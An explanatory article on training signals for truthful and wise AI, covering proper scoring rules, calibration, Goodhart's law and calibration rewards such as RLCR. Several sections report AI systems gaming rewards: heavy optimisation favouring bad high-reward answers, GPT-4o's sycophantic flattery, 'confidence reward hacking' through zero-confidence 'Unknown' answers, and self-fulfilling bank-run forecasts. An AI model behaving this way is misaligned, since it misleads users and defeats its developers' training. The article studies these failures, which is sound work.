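# Scoring truthfulness and wisdom in AI: scoring rules, ground truth and training signals

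## Truthfulness, wisdom and what a training signal must provide

Developers improve an AI model largely by scoring its outputs and adjusting it to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Arithmetic and computer code are easy to score, but advice often isn't, and the difficulty depends on the question. Suppose a client with an interest in a bill before parliament asks an adviser, human or machine, "Will this bill pass by June?" and "Should we stake the company on it?" Anyone can score the answer to the first question in June. The answer to the second can't be scored that way, because the client will see only how one choice turned out, years later and mixed with luck, and never how the other would have gone.

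The bill question calls for truthfulness and well-judged probabilities, while the company question calls for something closer to wisdom. A developer who wants to train for these qualities needs more precise definitions than people ordinarily use, because the definition determines what the score has to measure.

### Truthfulness, honesty and ground truth

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separate properties that everyday speech runs together. A truthful system states only what is true. An honest system states only what it believes. An undeluded system believes only what is true. For every statement S:

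- Truthful: states(S) ⟹ true(S)
- Honest: states(S) ⟹ believes(S)
- Undeluded: believes(S) ⟹ true(S)

A system that is honest and free of delusion is truthful, but honesty alone is not enough, because a sincere adviser who has miscounted the votes can honestly report a false total. Nobody meets the strict version of truthfulness, so Evans and colleagues call a system truthful if it rarely states falsehoods, and especially if it avoids "negligent" ones, which are unacceptably likely to be false and which an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. Because a system that never says anything would meet this standard, they also want it to state the truth when asked.

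They prefer truthfulness to honesty as a standard partly because it is easier to check. An evaluator can compare the statement with the world without a theory of what the AI system believes. They also worry that if training rewards a system both for honesty and for some convenient falsehood, the system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood, which they call "strategic delusion".

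Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If an adviser is calibrated, about 70% of the bills they give a 70% chance will pass. Evans and colleagues list calibration under "broad truthfulness", along with not using true statements to mislead. One vote can't show whether 70% was the right number, though a few hundred votes come close. A scoring rule is a function that gives each stated probability a numerical score once the outcome is known.

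Such marks depend on ground truth, an answer fixed independently of the system and its graders. The vote in June is ground truth for the bill question. Evans and colleagues use the phrase more loosely. Their "ground truth process" is whatever procedure decides that a statement is unacceptably likely to be false, and it could consist of a few experts, a prediction market or other AI systems. For a claim about the weather on some day next year, evaluators can compare the stated confidence with their own estimate from past seasons. For the effect of minimum wages on employment, where informed people disagree without obvious error, Evans and colleagues suggest penalising overconfident statements and accepting suitably hedged ones. The evaluators are then applying their own considered judgement, which may be good but is not independent of them as the vote is.

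### Rival definitions of wisdom

One source of proposals for wise AI in 2024 was an essay competition run by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI. Cotton-Barratt (2024) announced it on 16 April, with $25,000 in prizes, in *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. The competition grew out of a worry that machines would learn to automate smart actions faster than wise ones, and its suggested topics included how to build metrics for wisdom. According to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, it drew 90 entries, and the judges awarded four top prizes and ten runner-up prizes. Chris Leong and Gabriel Recchia each won a top prize for work on training. AI Impacts (2024) published winning essays on its site that October.

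The other source was *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024), a paper by eleven psychologists and computer scientists. *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published the final version in February 2026.

For the competition, Cotton-Barratt defined wisdom as "thinking/planning which is good at avoiding large-scale errors". In a typical failure, each step of a plan follows cleverly from the one before, but the planners lose sight of their purpose and end up working against it. For example, a company might find excellent lobbyists, financing and a launch date for a product it had no good reason to make.

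Johnson and colleagues instead define wisdom by the problems it addresses. They describe it as a set of abilities for handling intractable problems, which analytic techniques such as optimisation can't solve, perhaps because the values at stake share no common scale. Some of these abilities are object-level strategies (rules of thumb, stories about how events will unfold, formal calculations), which produce candidate answers. Others are metacognitive strategies, which manage the object-level ones by finding the information a rule of thumb needs, choosing between rules that conflict, and checking whether the result makes sense. In one of the paper's examples, Daphne, a world-class cardiologist, consults a junior colleague because he knows more about a patient's history. "Trust your judgment" and "trust knowledgeable experts" are both decent rules, and Daphne's wisdom lies in seeing which one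 fits the case.

The prizewinners added their own definitions. Rudolf Laine tied much of wisdom to "amortised optimisation", which means solving a problem by drawing on past data and computation instead of searching through alternatives on the spot. Inherited custom is an example. David Manley, a philosopher on the panel, objected that people can follow custom wisely or superstitiously, and that the wise have clear reasons for relying on it. Thane Ruthenis defined wisdom as heuristics that predict what will happen if one follows other heuristics, which is close to Johnson and colleagues' definition. Oscar Delaney took wisdom to be intuitive and hard to justify, and concluded that developers should prefer careful reasoners whose arguments a human can check.

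These definitions call for different marking schemes. Under Cotton-Barratt's definition, a marker needs to know which large errors a plan avoided, and so needs to know the outcomes or have a good estimate of them. Johnson and colleagues say that an evaluation of wisdom must judge the reasoning process as well as the outcome. On Delaney's view, there is no visible reasoning to mark. Cotton-Barratt and Johnson and colleagues agree on enough to support a working definition of wisdom as good judgement on problems that no known method solves, including knowing which way of thinking fits the case.

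### How a reward changes a model

A training signal is the number or example a learning algorithm uses to make some outputs more likely than others. In reinforcement learning (RL), the signal is a reward. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes RL as a loop of sampling a model's answers to a prompt, giving each answer a reward, and adjusting the model's parameters so that answers with higher rewards become more probable.

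A widely used version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each answer with others to the same prompt. If an answer earns reward r, and the group's rewards have mean r̄ and standard deviation σ, its "advantage" is

A = (r − r̄) / σ.

Suppose the model writes four answers, and one scores 1 while the others score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the rewarded answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. The update makes the rewarded answer more likely and the others less likely. If all four had received the same mark, the reward would have changed nothing. Training depends on differences between marks, so a signal that gives decent and poor advice the same mark is useless here, however fair it is.

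Reinforcement learning (RL) also works only on answers that the model produces. Clay and colleagues trained models to output a particular line from a film, rewarding only the complete line. A model with 7 billion parameters, which initially produced the line with a probability of about 3.5%, learned to do so after 40 steps without progress. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never did. They also found that RL can teach behaviour the starting model almost never shows if the reward gives partial credit that is correct and fine-grained enough. Quoting a film is a toy task, but the same problem applies to training a model to give advice. If the model seldom gives wise advice, a pass-or-fail reward may leave nothing to reinforce, so the signal has to rank the mediocre answers correctly too.

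Another difficulty is that training rewards the whole output rather than whatever made it good. Johnson and colleagues point out that an answer may please a human judge for the wrong reasons, so that training produces a system that imitates a wise person's decisions without the metacognition behind them. Training can also change traits that the reward does not target. If the better answers in a batch also happen to be more self-assured, for example, the model becomes more self-assured. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) models this effect with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in which a trait spreads to the extent that it is associated with fitness, and substitutes reward for fitness. In language models trained with GRPO, the paper's estimates closely tracked the measured traits, including those that the reward did not target.

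### Marks for evaluation and marks for training

Evaluating a model takes far fewer scores than training it, so each score can be made more carefully. In an experiment on legal questions, *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) tested a model on 320 questions but trained it with 476 updates of 32 answers each. That required about 15,000 scores in a run of roughly four hours on a single chip. A panel of senior lawyers could not score answers that quickly, so training tends to use a faster substitute for the judgement the developer really wants. The model then changes in whatever way raises its score on that substitute.

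Goodhart's law is that a measure used in place of a goal stops tracking the goal once someone optimises the measure hard. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the observation about monetary policy in 1975. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how the law applies to language models. Early in training, high reward goes with real quality, but strong optimisation then pushes the model towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data, and the evaluator scores these wrongly.

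*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a numerical example. A model can give three answers, A, B and C. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature, and C is a rare, bad answer with a great deal of that feature. Over the model's ordinary outputs, the reward appears to track quality well, with a correlation of about 0.88. A standard training objective, which Clay and colleagues also use, maximises the expected reward divided by a constant c, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The best policy under this objective gives each answer its starting probability times exp(reward/c), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. A smaller c means harder optimisation.

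| | True quality | Reward | Share at start | Share at c = 0.05 | Share at c = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9 | 0.62 | 49% | 89% | 31% |
| Answer B | 0.6 | 0.48 | 49% | 5% | 0% |
| Answer C | 0.4 | 0.64 | 2% | 5% | 69% |
| Average reward | | | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Average quality | | | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.55 |

Light optimisation improves quality by moving the model from B to A. Heavy optimisation raises the reward slightly more but leaves quality well below where it started. An evaluator who drew a hundred answers from the starting model would have seen C about twice, and so would have had little reason to distrust the reward.

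Sahoo and Shenk trained a model with rewards for citations, legal jargon and length, and its accuracy on yes-or-no legal questions fell from 50%, which is chance, to 7.2%. Accuracy fell mainly because the model mostly stopped answering, with the share of replies containing a properly formatted answer dropping from 90% to 11%. Part of this drop may be due to the set-up, since replies grew until they hit a length limit that cut off the answer line at the end. The reward was also never much of a guide to correctness, so the experiment is only loosely an example of a good measure becoming a bad one when a model is trained on it.

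A case from a deployed product is closer to the advice problem. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as calling this signal "often useful", because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model gave answers aimed at pleasing users, which validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and the company began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The new reward was one of several changes, so it may not have been the only cause. Still, a client who wants to be told to stake the company will give that advice a thumbs-up on the day they receive it.

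### Four tests for a signal

Any signal that someone proposes for training, whether for forecasts or for wisdom, has to face four questions.

1. Does it track the goal? Better answers should get higher marks, and for the right reasons.
2. Is it available in quantity? A training run needs thousands of marks at the least, over varied cases.
3. Does it arrive in time? A mark that takes ten years can't steer a model that its developer will replace within one.
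4. Does it hold up when optimised? The marks must still track the goal on the outputs that training itself brings about.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He names five properties that help: agreement on what a good solution is, fast checking, checking of many solutions at once, low noise, and scores that rank solutions by how good they are. His example of a hard case is a diet of bison and broccoli, which is quick to propose but takes years to verify. The first three tests largely overlap with Wei's list. The list has no counterpart to the fourth test but needs one, because low noise on ordinary outputs is not enough, as the reward in the table shows.

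Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, adds in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduces that the environment has to be resettable, so that a model can make a fresh attempt. Forecasters get something like this from a steady supply of new bills, elections and prices, but the company in the example can be staked only once. A developer who wants to train an adviser for that question has to score its answers by something else, such as experts' opinions, early signs of the outcome or the quality of the reasoning, and each of these can fail a different test.

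## How proper scoring rules reward honest probabilities

In June the client learns whether the bill passed and can score the adviser's 70% forecast. If the scoring formula is badly chosen, an adviser who believes 70% can expect a better score by announcing a different probability. Meteorologists met this problem early because they issue probabilities daily and want to know how good their forecasts are. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) recount in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that Glenn Brier was the first to look for a formula that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", in 1950. John McCarthy first clearly stated the general condition for such a formula in 1956.

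### Definition and proof

Let q be the stated probability of an event, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Write S(q, y) for the score. Here it is a penalty, so lower is better, though some authors reverse the sign. A forecaster who believes that the event has probability p expects a penalty of

p · S(q, 1) + (1 − p) · S(q, 0).

The rule is proper if, whatever p is, no report has a lower expected penalty than q = p. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty. Strictness matters because a rule that gave every report the same penalty would also be proper.

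Two strictly proper rules dominate in practice:

- Brier score: (q − y)²
- Logarithmic score: −ln q if the event happens, and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't

Developers also use the logarithmic score as the loss when they train language models to predict text, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023).

For the Brier score the proof takes one line. The expected penalty is

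p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p), which reflects how uncertain the event is. The other term, (q − p)², is zero if the report is honest and positive otherwise.

Absolute error, |q − y|, is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose an adviser believes an event has probability p and reports q, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The adviser's expected error is p + q − 2pq. For p = 0.7, this is 0.7 − 0.4q, which falls as q rises, so an adviser who believes 70% minimizes the expected error by reporting 100%.

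| Report, given a belief of 0.7 | Expected absolute error | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, make the same criticism of the "linear score", which is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. On a yes-or-no question, this score equals one minus the absolute error.

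Proper scoring rules matter even when the forecaster isn't trying to cheat, as with a simple statistical model. If an event happens 70% of the time, a model that always says 100% has an average absolute error of 0.30, while a model that correctly says 70% has an average of 0.42. An evaluator who used absolute error would therefore deploy the wrong model. *Scoring probabilistic forecasts* (2007) argues on these grounds that only proper scores evaluate forecasts consistently, whether or not anyone is trying to influence a forecaster.

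There are infinitely many proper rules, and a picture that goes back to the mathematician Leonard Savage shows how to construct them. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls it perhaps the best way to think about them. If the report is fixed at 0.7, the expected Brier penalty plotted against the true probability p is a straight line, 0.49 − 0.4p. Honest reports trace out the curve p(1 − p), which bulges upwards. The line touches the curve at p = 0.7 and lies above it everywhere else, so for any other p an honest report has a lower expected penalty. The ends of the line give the penalties for reporting 0.7, which are 0.49 if the event doesn't happen and 0.09 if it does. The tangents to any other curve that bulges upwards throughout give a strictly proper rule in the same way. Gneiting and Raftery prove this for forecasts of any kind of quantity, along with the converse, that every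 proper rule (leaving aside some badly behaved ones) comes from such a curve.

### Calibration, discrimination and base uncertainty

An average Brier score does not reveal what a forecaster is good or bad at. To find out, an evaluator can sort the forecasts into groups that share the same stated probability. Suppose group k contains a share w of all the forecasts, with stated probability q, and the event happened in a fraction f of its cases. Let b be the base rate, the fraction of all cases in which the event happened. Then, summing over the groups,

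average Brier score = Σ w(q − f)² − Σ w(f − b)² + b(1 − b).

The first sum is miscalibration, the gap between the probabilities the forecaster stated and how often the events happened. The second is discrimination, how far the forecaster separated likely cases from unlikely ones. Greater discrimination lowers the penalty. The last term is base uncertainty, which depends only on the questions.

Suppose three advisers forecast the same 100 bills, of which 40 pass.

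| Adviser | Forecasts | Passed | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate | 40% for all 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Careful | 70% for 50 bills, 10% for the other 50 | 35 and 5 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Overconfident | 90% and 0% for the same two groups | 35 and 5 | 0.025 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.175 |

The base-rate adviser is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless, because they give every bill the same probability and so can't help a client decide which ones to prepare for. The overconfident adviser is the worst calibrated of the three but much more helpful, and a client who notices the pattern can read "90%" as 70% and "0%" as 10%.

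*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) shows that this kind of repair works even while the forecasts are still coming in. Each time the forecaster states a probability, the client replaces it with how often the event happened on the earlier occasions when the forecaster gave that same probability. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by as much as the original miscalibration, whatever the sequence of events. Nobody can add discrimination from outside in this way, because discrimination requires knowledge of the cases.

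Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that calibration doesn't require knowledge. A randomised procedure can guarantee calibrated weather forecasts in the long run without any information about what drives the weather. Foster and Hart conclude that experts should be judged by the Brier score and not by a calibration test alone, and *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) starts from the same point.

Real forecasts rarely fall into a few distinct groups, and an analyst's choice of groups can change the result. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, avoid this choice by fitting a curve that gives the observed frequency for each stated probability and never slopes downwards. They applied it to four services' forecasts from 2016 and 2017 of whether solar flares above a certain strength would occur the next day.

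| Solar flare forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA (United States) | 0.006 | 0.073 | 0.144 | 0.449 |
| Royal Observatory of Belgium | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.172 | 0.515 |
| Korean Space Weather Agency | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.184 | infinite |
| Trinity College Dublin | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.193 | 0.587 |

Flares occurred in about 30% of cases, so base uncertainty was 0.211. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have received that same score. The Korean forecasts were about as well calibrated as NOAA's but beat this constant forecast by only 0.027, compared with 0.067 for NOAA's.

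Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they come from exactly the same set of questions, because some sets are inherently more uncertain than others. A common remedy is a "skill score", which expresses the improvement over a reference forecast as a fraction of the improvement a perfect forecast would achieve. The careful adviser's skill score would be (0.24 − 0.15)/0.24, or 0.375. But skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For the Brier skill score, the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows, so the problem matters mainly for short records.

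### Scores as averages over decisions

People usually want a probability to help them make a decision. Suppose the client can prepare for the bill. Preparing for a bill that fails causes a loss of t, and not preparing for a bill that passes causes a loss of 1 − t. If the bill passes with probability p, the expected loss is (1 − p)t from preparing and p(1 − t) from not preparing. Preparing therefore has the lower expected loss whenever p is above t. A client with t = 0.2, for whom being unprepared for a bill that passes is four times as bad as preparing for one that fails, should prepare at any probability above 20%.

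This gives a simple way to score the adviser: charge them whatever the client loses by acting on the stated probability. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) writes this loss as

L(t) equals 1 − t if the event happens and q < t. It equals t if the event doesn't happen and q ≥ t, and 0 otherwise.

Each of these rules is proper but not strictly proper, since it registers only which side of t the report falls on. In 1989 the statistician Mark Schervish showed that, apart from technical exceptions, every proper score for yes-or-no questions is a weighted sum of such losses over all thresholds between 0 and 1. The Brier score weights them all equally. With a weight of 2 throughout, the sum when the event happens is

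∫ 2(1 − t) dt, taken from q to 1, which equals (1 − q)²,

and when it doesn't happen the sum is ∫ 2t dt from 0 to q, which equals q².

This also explains the penalty for exaggerating. If an adviser believes 70% and says 90%, they mislead only the clients whose thresholds lie between 0.7 and 0.9. Each of those clients prepares when they shouldn't, at an extra expected cost of t − 0.7. Adding up these extra costs across the thresholds, with a weight of 2, gives 0.04, the difference between the expected Brier scores of 0.25 for saying 90% and 0.21 for saying 70%.

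Plain accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no calls, depends only on which side of 50% each forecast falls, so it treats forecasts of 51% and 99% the same. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, study formulas for combining two sources' probabilities. When one source reports 30% and the other 80%, the formulas give answers from 55% to 86%. Four of them lead to the same decision at a 50% threshold, so accuracy could not distinguish between those four on such a case.

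The logarithmic score, by contrast, gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. The weight at threshold t is 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at one half but about 101 at 1%. Suppose an event has a 1% chance and a forecaster says 0.1%. Under the Brier score, this error raises the expected penalty by exactly as much as calling an even chance 50.9%. Under the logarithmic score, it raises the expected penalty by almost ninety times as much as that second error. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, objected that the logarithmic rule makes giving zero probability to something extremely improbable "an unforgivable sin". Whether that is too harsh depends on how the forecast is used. The difference between one in a hundred and one in a thousand may determine whether someone insures against a flood, but someone choosing whether to carry an umbrella can ignore it.

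Choosing a scoring rule therefore means deciding which errors matter. In the solar flare data, the Brier score ranks the Korean forecasts above Trinity College Dublin's, but the logarithmic score ranks them below. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend plotting the average loss at every threshold instead of relying on one number. On that plot, the Dublin forecasts have lower losses up to a threshold of about 0.3 and the Korean ones have lower losses above 0.5, so a user who must act on small probabilities should prefer Dublin's. NOAA's forecasts are better than the Korean ones for any use.

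Waghmare and Ziegel point out that more data won't remove such disagreements. Any proper rule ranks a perfect forecaster first in the long run, but two proper rules can still rank imperfect forecasters differently. They advise choosing a rule to suit the application, and they cite work that builds one from the decision maker's costs. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) takes this approach in medicine, fixing the relative cost of the two kinds of error and averaging over populations.

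### What the guarantee depends on

The proof that reporting honest probabilities gives the best expected score assumes that the question resolves, that somebody has fixed its criteria beforehand, that the forecast does not change the outcome, and that the forecaster cares only about the expected score.

A question that never resolves has no y to put into the formula. If a question might not resolve, the report with the lowest expected penalty can differ from the adviser's probability of the event. Suppose the client will cancel the question if the bill never reaches a vote, and the adviser gives the bill a 40% chance of passing, a 20% chance of being voted down and a 40% chance of no vote. The adviser minimizes the expected penalty by reporting 0.4/0.6, or 67%, despite giving the bill only a 40% chance of becoming law.

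Vague criteria shift the target as well. If parliament passes a heavily amended version, does that count as "this bill"? An adviser who doesn't know will do best by forecasting the client's ruling rather than the vote. (Methods for scoring against a noisy answer key exist, but they need further assumptions.)

McCarthy explicitly assumed in 1956 that the forecaster could not influence the event. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give an example where this assumption fails. A forecast of rising Covid-19 cases leads governments to impose social distancing, which prevents the cases. In extreme situations, no forecast is correct once announced.

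Influence can also make dishonesty pay when honest forecasts are available. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper's AI system that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, with readers who withdraw their money if the prediction alarms them. They suppose that a published probability q leads to an actual probability of

q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9).

Three forecasts then match the probability of a run that they produce: 10%, 60% and 90%. But a forecast of 100% has the lowest expected Brier score, because it makes the run about 95% likely and brings the expected penalty down to 0.054, compared with 0.09 for a forecast of 10%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest when forecasts influence outcomes. In their toy simulations with the Brier score, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common.

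One remedy is to ask for conditional forecasts, such as the number of cases with social distancing and the number without. Boeken and colleagues show that a correct forecast exists again if the forecast affects the outcome only through the choice of policy. But ordinary proper scores still generally fail to elicit it, because the forecaster can influence which policy the government picks, and so which half of the forecast is scored.

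Forecasters often want something other than a good expected score, most clearly in competitions. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes two forecasters competing for a single prize, which goes to the better score. The first believes an event has an 80% chance and the second believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If the first instead reports more than 90%, they win if the event happens, so their chance of winning rises to 80%. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games, said he had modelled his competitors' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the prizes.

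Witkowski and colleagues prove that no competition with a deterministic rule for picking the winner can always make honesty the strictly best policy. Their solution is a lottery in which forecasters with better scores have a better chance of winning the prize. This restores the incentive to report honestly, but the most accurate forecaster may lose.

### What no score rewards

A forecaster can satisfy all these conditions and still be of little help, because a scoring rule doesn't assess whether a question is worth asking. The company that planned to launch a product it had no good reason to make could have had excellent forecasts of its financing and launch date. Its forecasters would not have earned a better score for pointing out that somebody should ask whether anyone wanted the product. If forecasters choose their own questions, the rule may even encourage them to avoid uncertain ones.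 An honest forecaster who answers only questions with a 99% chance of a yes can expect a Brier score of about 0.01, while one who answers only questions with even chances can expect 0.25.

Scores are also a weak check on extremes. Waghmare and Ziegel report that when the forecast is a whole distribution, any true distribution has an alternative with almost the same expected score but a different tail. A forecaster estimating how much money the company might lose could therefore misjudge how quickly the probability falls as losses grow, with almost no effect on the expected score.

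Scoring rules also don't reward forecasters for saying what to do. A client who hears that the venture has a 30% chance of failing still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which depends on what failure would mean to the people involved. The forecaster's penalty is the same whether the outcome is welcome or disastrous. In the bank example, honest forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected Brier score of 0.09, although the first would probably let the bank survive and the second would probably cause it to fail.

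## Training models on outcomes that resolve

When a question has a known answer, developers usually train a model on it with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer with a chance p of being right has an expected reward of p, while "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing has the higher expected reward even when the odds against the guess are fifty to one. The reward also doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so training does nothing to make a wild guess sound less certain than a fact.

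In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each answer in this dataset depends on two paragraphs mixed in with irrelevant ones. The researchers removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. Training on correctness alone raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%. But the trained model's stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.37, the same as if it had claimed 100% confidence every time.

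### RLCR: a reward for correctness and confidence

The remedy that Damani and colleagues propose is RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons about the question, gives an answer, analyses how uncertain that answer is, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The reward is correctness minus the Brier score:

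R = c − (q − c)².

At 80% confidence, a correct answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one loses 0.64. At 10% confidence, a wrong answer loses only 0.01.

This seems to leave a loophole. A model could give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state 0% confidence, and get a perfect Brier score. But the formula for the expected Brier score in the previous section shows that this doesn't pay. If an answer has a chance p of being right, its expected reward is

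p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

Whatever answer a model gives, the best confidence to state is p, the probability that the answer is correct. The model then earns p² on average, which is 0 for an answer sure to be wrong, 0.25 for one with an even chance of being right and 0.81 for one with a 90% chance. Because p² rises with p, the best policy is to give the most likely answer and state its probability honestly.

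The logarithmic score fails in the same place, although it is also strictly proper. With honest confidence, correctness plus the log score (written as a reward) averages

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The model does better by writing nonsense and reporting zero confidence in it, which earns 0, than by giving an answer with an even chance of being right, which earns about −0.19 on average.

Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with ordinary training on HotpotQA and on six datasets not used in training. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

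| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward plus a second model that rates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and almost eliminated the calibration error. Using the second model worked nearly as well on that dataset, but it requires training and running two large models instead of one.

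Most of what RLCR added was calibration rather than discrimination. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always said so would have had a Brier score of 0.235, and RLCR's was 0.21. Given one right answer and one wrong one, RLCR's confidence was higher for the right one about 69% of the time, compared with 50%, a coin toss, after ordinary training. On the other datasets its calibration error was still 0.21, which is better than the alternatives but a long way from trustworthy. (Whether such training improves judgement more broadly is a question for a later section.)

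### Confidence reward hacking

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) define "confidence reward hacking" as a model giving a wrong answer with almost no confidence because that scores better than an honest attempt. They work out which rewards allow it. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer at confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. If the pair is proper and the model honestly reports its probability p of being right, its average reward changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p). An answer that is more likely to be right therefore never scores lower on average, provided that f(q) ≥ g(q) at every level of confidence. Since f rises with confidence and g falls, it is enough to check this near zero.

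RLCR only just avoids rewarding a wrong answer more than a right one. At zero confidence, both get a reward of 0. Doubling the weight on the Brier score would lower the right answer's reward to −1 and leave the wrong answer's at 0. If the log score replaced the Brier score, the right answer's reward would fall without limit as confidence approached zero.

| Average reward with honest confidence, by chance of being right | 0% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
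|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Correctness minus half the Brier score | 0 | 0.055 | 0.375 | 0.855 |
| Correctness minus the Brier score (RLCR) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 0 | −0.08 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Correctness plus the log score | 0 | −0.23 | −0.19 | 0.57 |

With the doubled Brier score, a deliberately wrong answer scores higher than any honest attempt with less than a 50% chance of being correct, and with the log score that threshold rises to about 65%.

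Damani and colleagues had tried hackable rewards without finding clear evidence of hacking, but Tan and colleagues found it when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a similar version of HotpotQA. With correctness-only training, the model got 63% of the easy questions and 21% of the hard ones right. Adding the log score cut these figures to 20% and 2%, and adding the doubled Brier score cut them to 53% and 10%. With RLCR's reward they were 63% and 20%, almost the same as with correctness alone. Where accuracy dropped, it dropped proportionally more on the hard questions, as the theory predicts. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

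The damage varied widely between datasets. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, both hackable rewards reduced accuracy to roughly zero, even on the set's easy problems, 53% of which were solved by a model trained only on correctness. On another mathematics set, the doubled Brier score made almost no difference.

A client may well prefer "Unknown" to a guess with a 30% chance of being right, but the log score sets the cut-off at 65% by accident, and the client never learns the model's best guess. Tan and colleagues describe a scheme, from work by Adam Kalai and colleagues, in which the cut-off t is chosen deliberately. It gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above t. For t = 0.75, a wrong answer scores −3. Tan and colleagues prove that adding up such schemes over many thresholds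 produces exactly the rewards that can't be hacked, apart from constant offsets. Schervish's construction for proper scores is much the same.

### Training on real events

A sensible forecast of whether a bill will pass can still score badly, because the outcome is partly a matter of chance, whereas a HotpotQA question already has an answer. Waiting for votes also takes too long if a developer needs thousands of results. Developers usually avoid the wait by using events that happened after the model's training data ends. The model can't have read about these events, and the developer already has the results.

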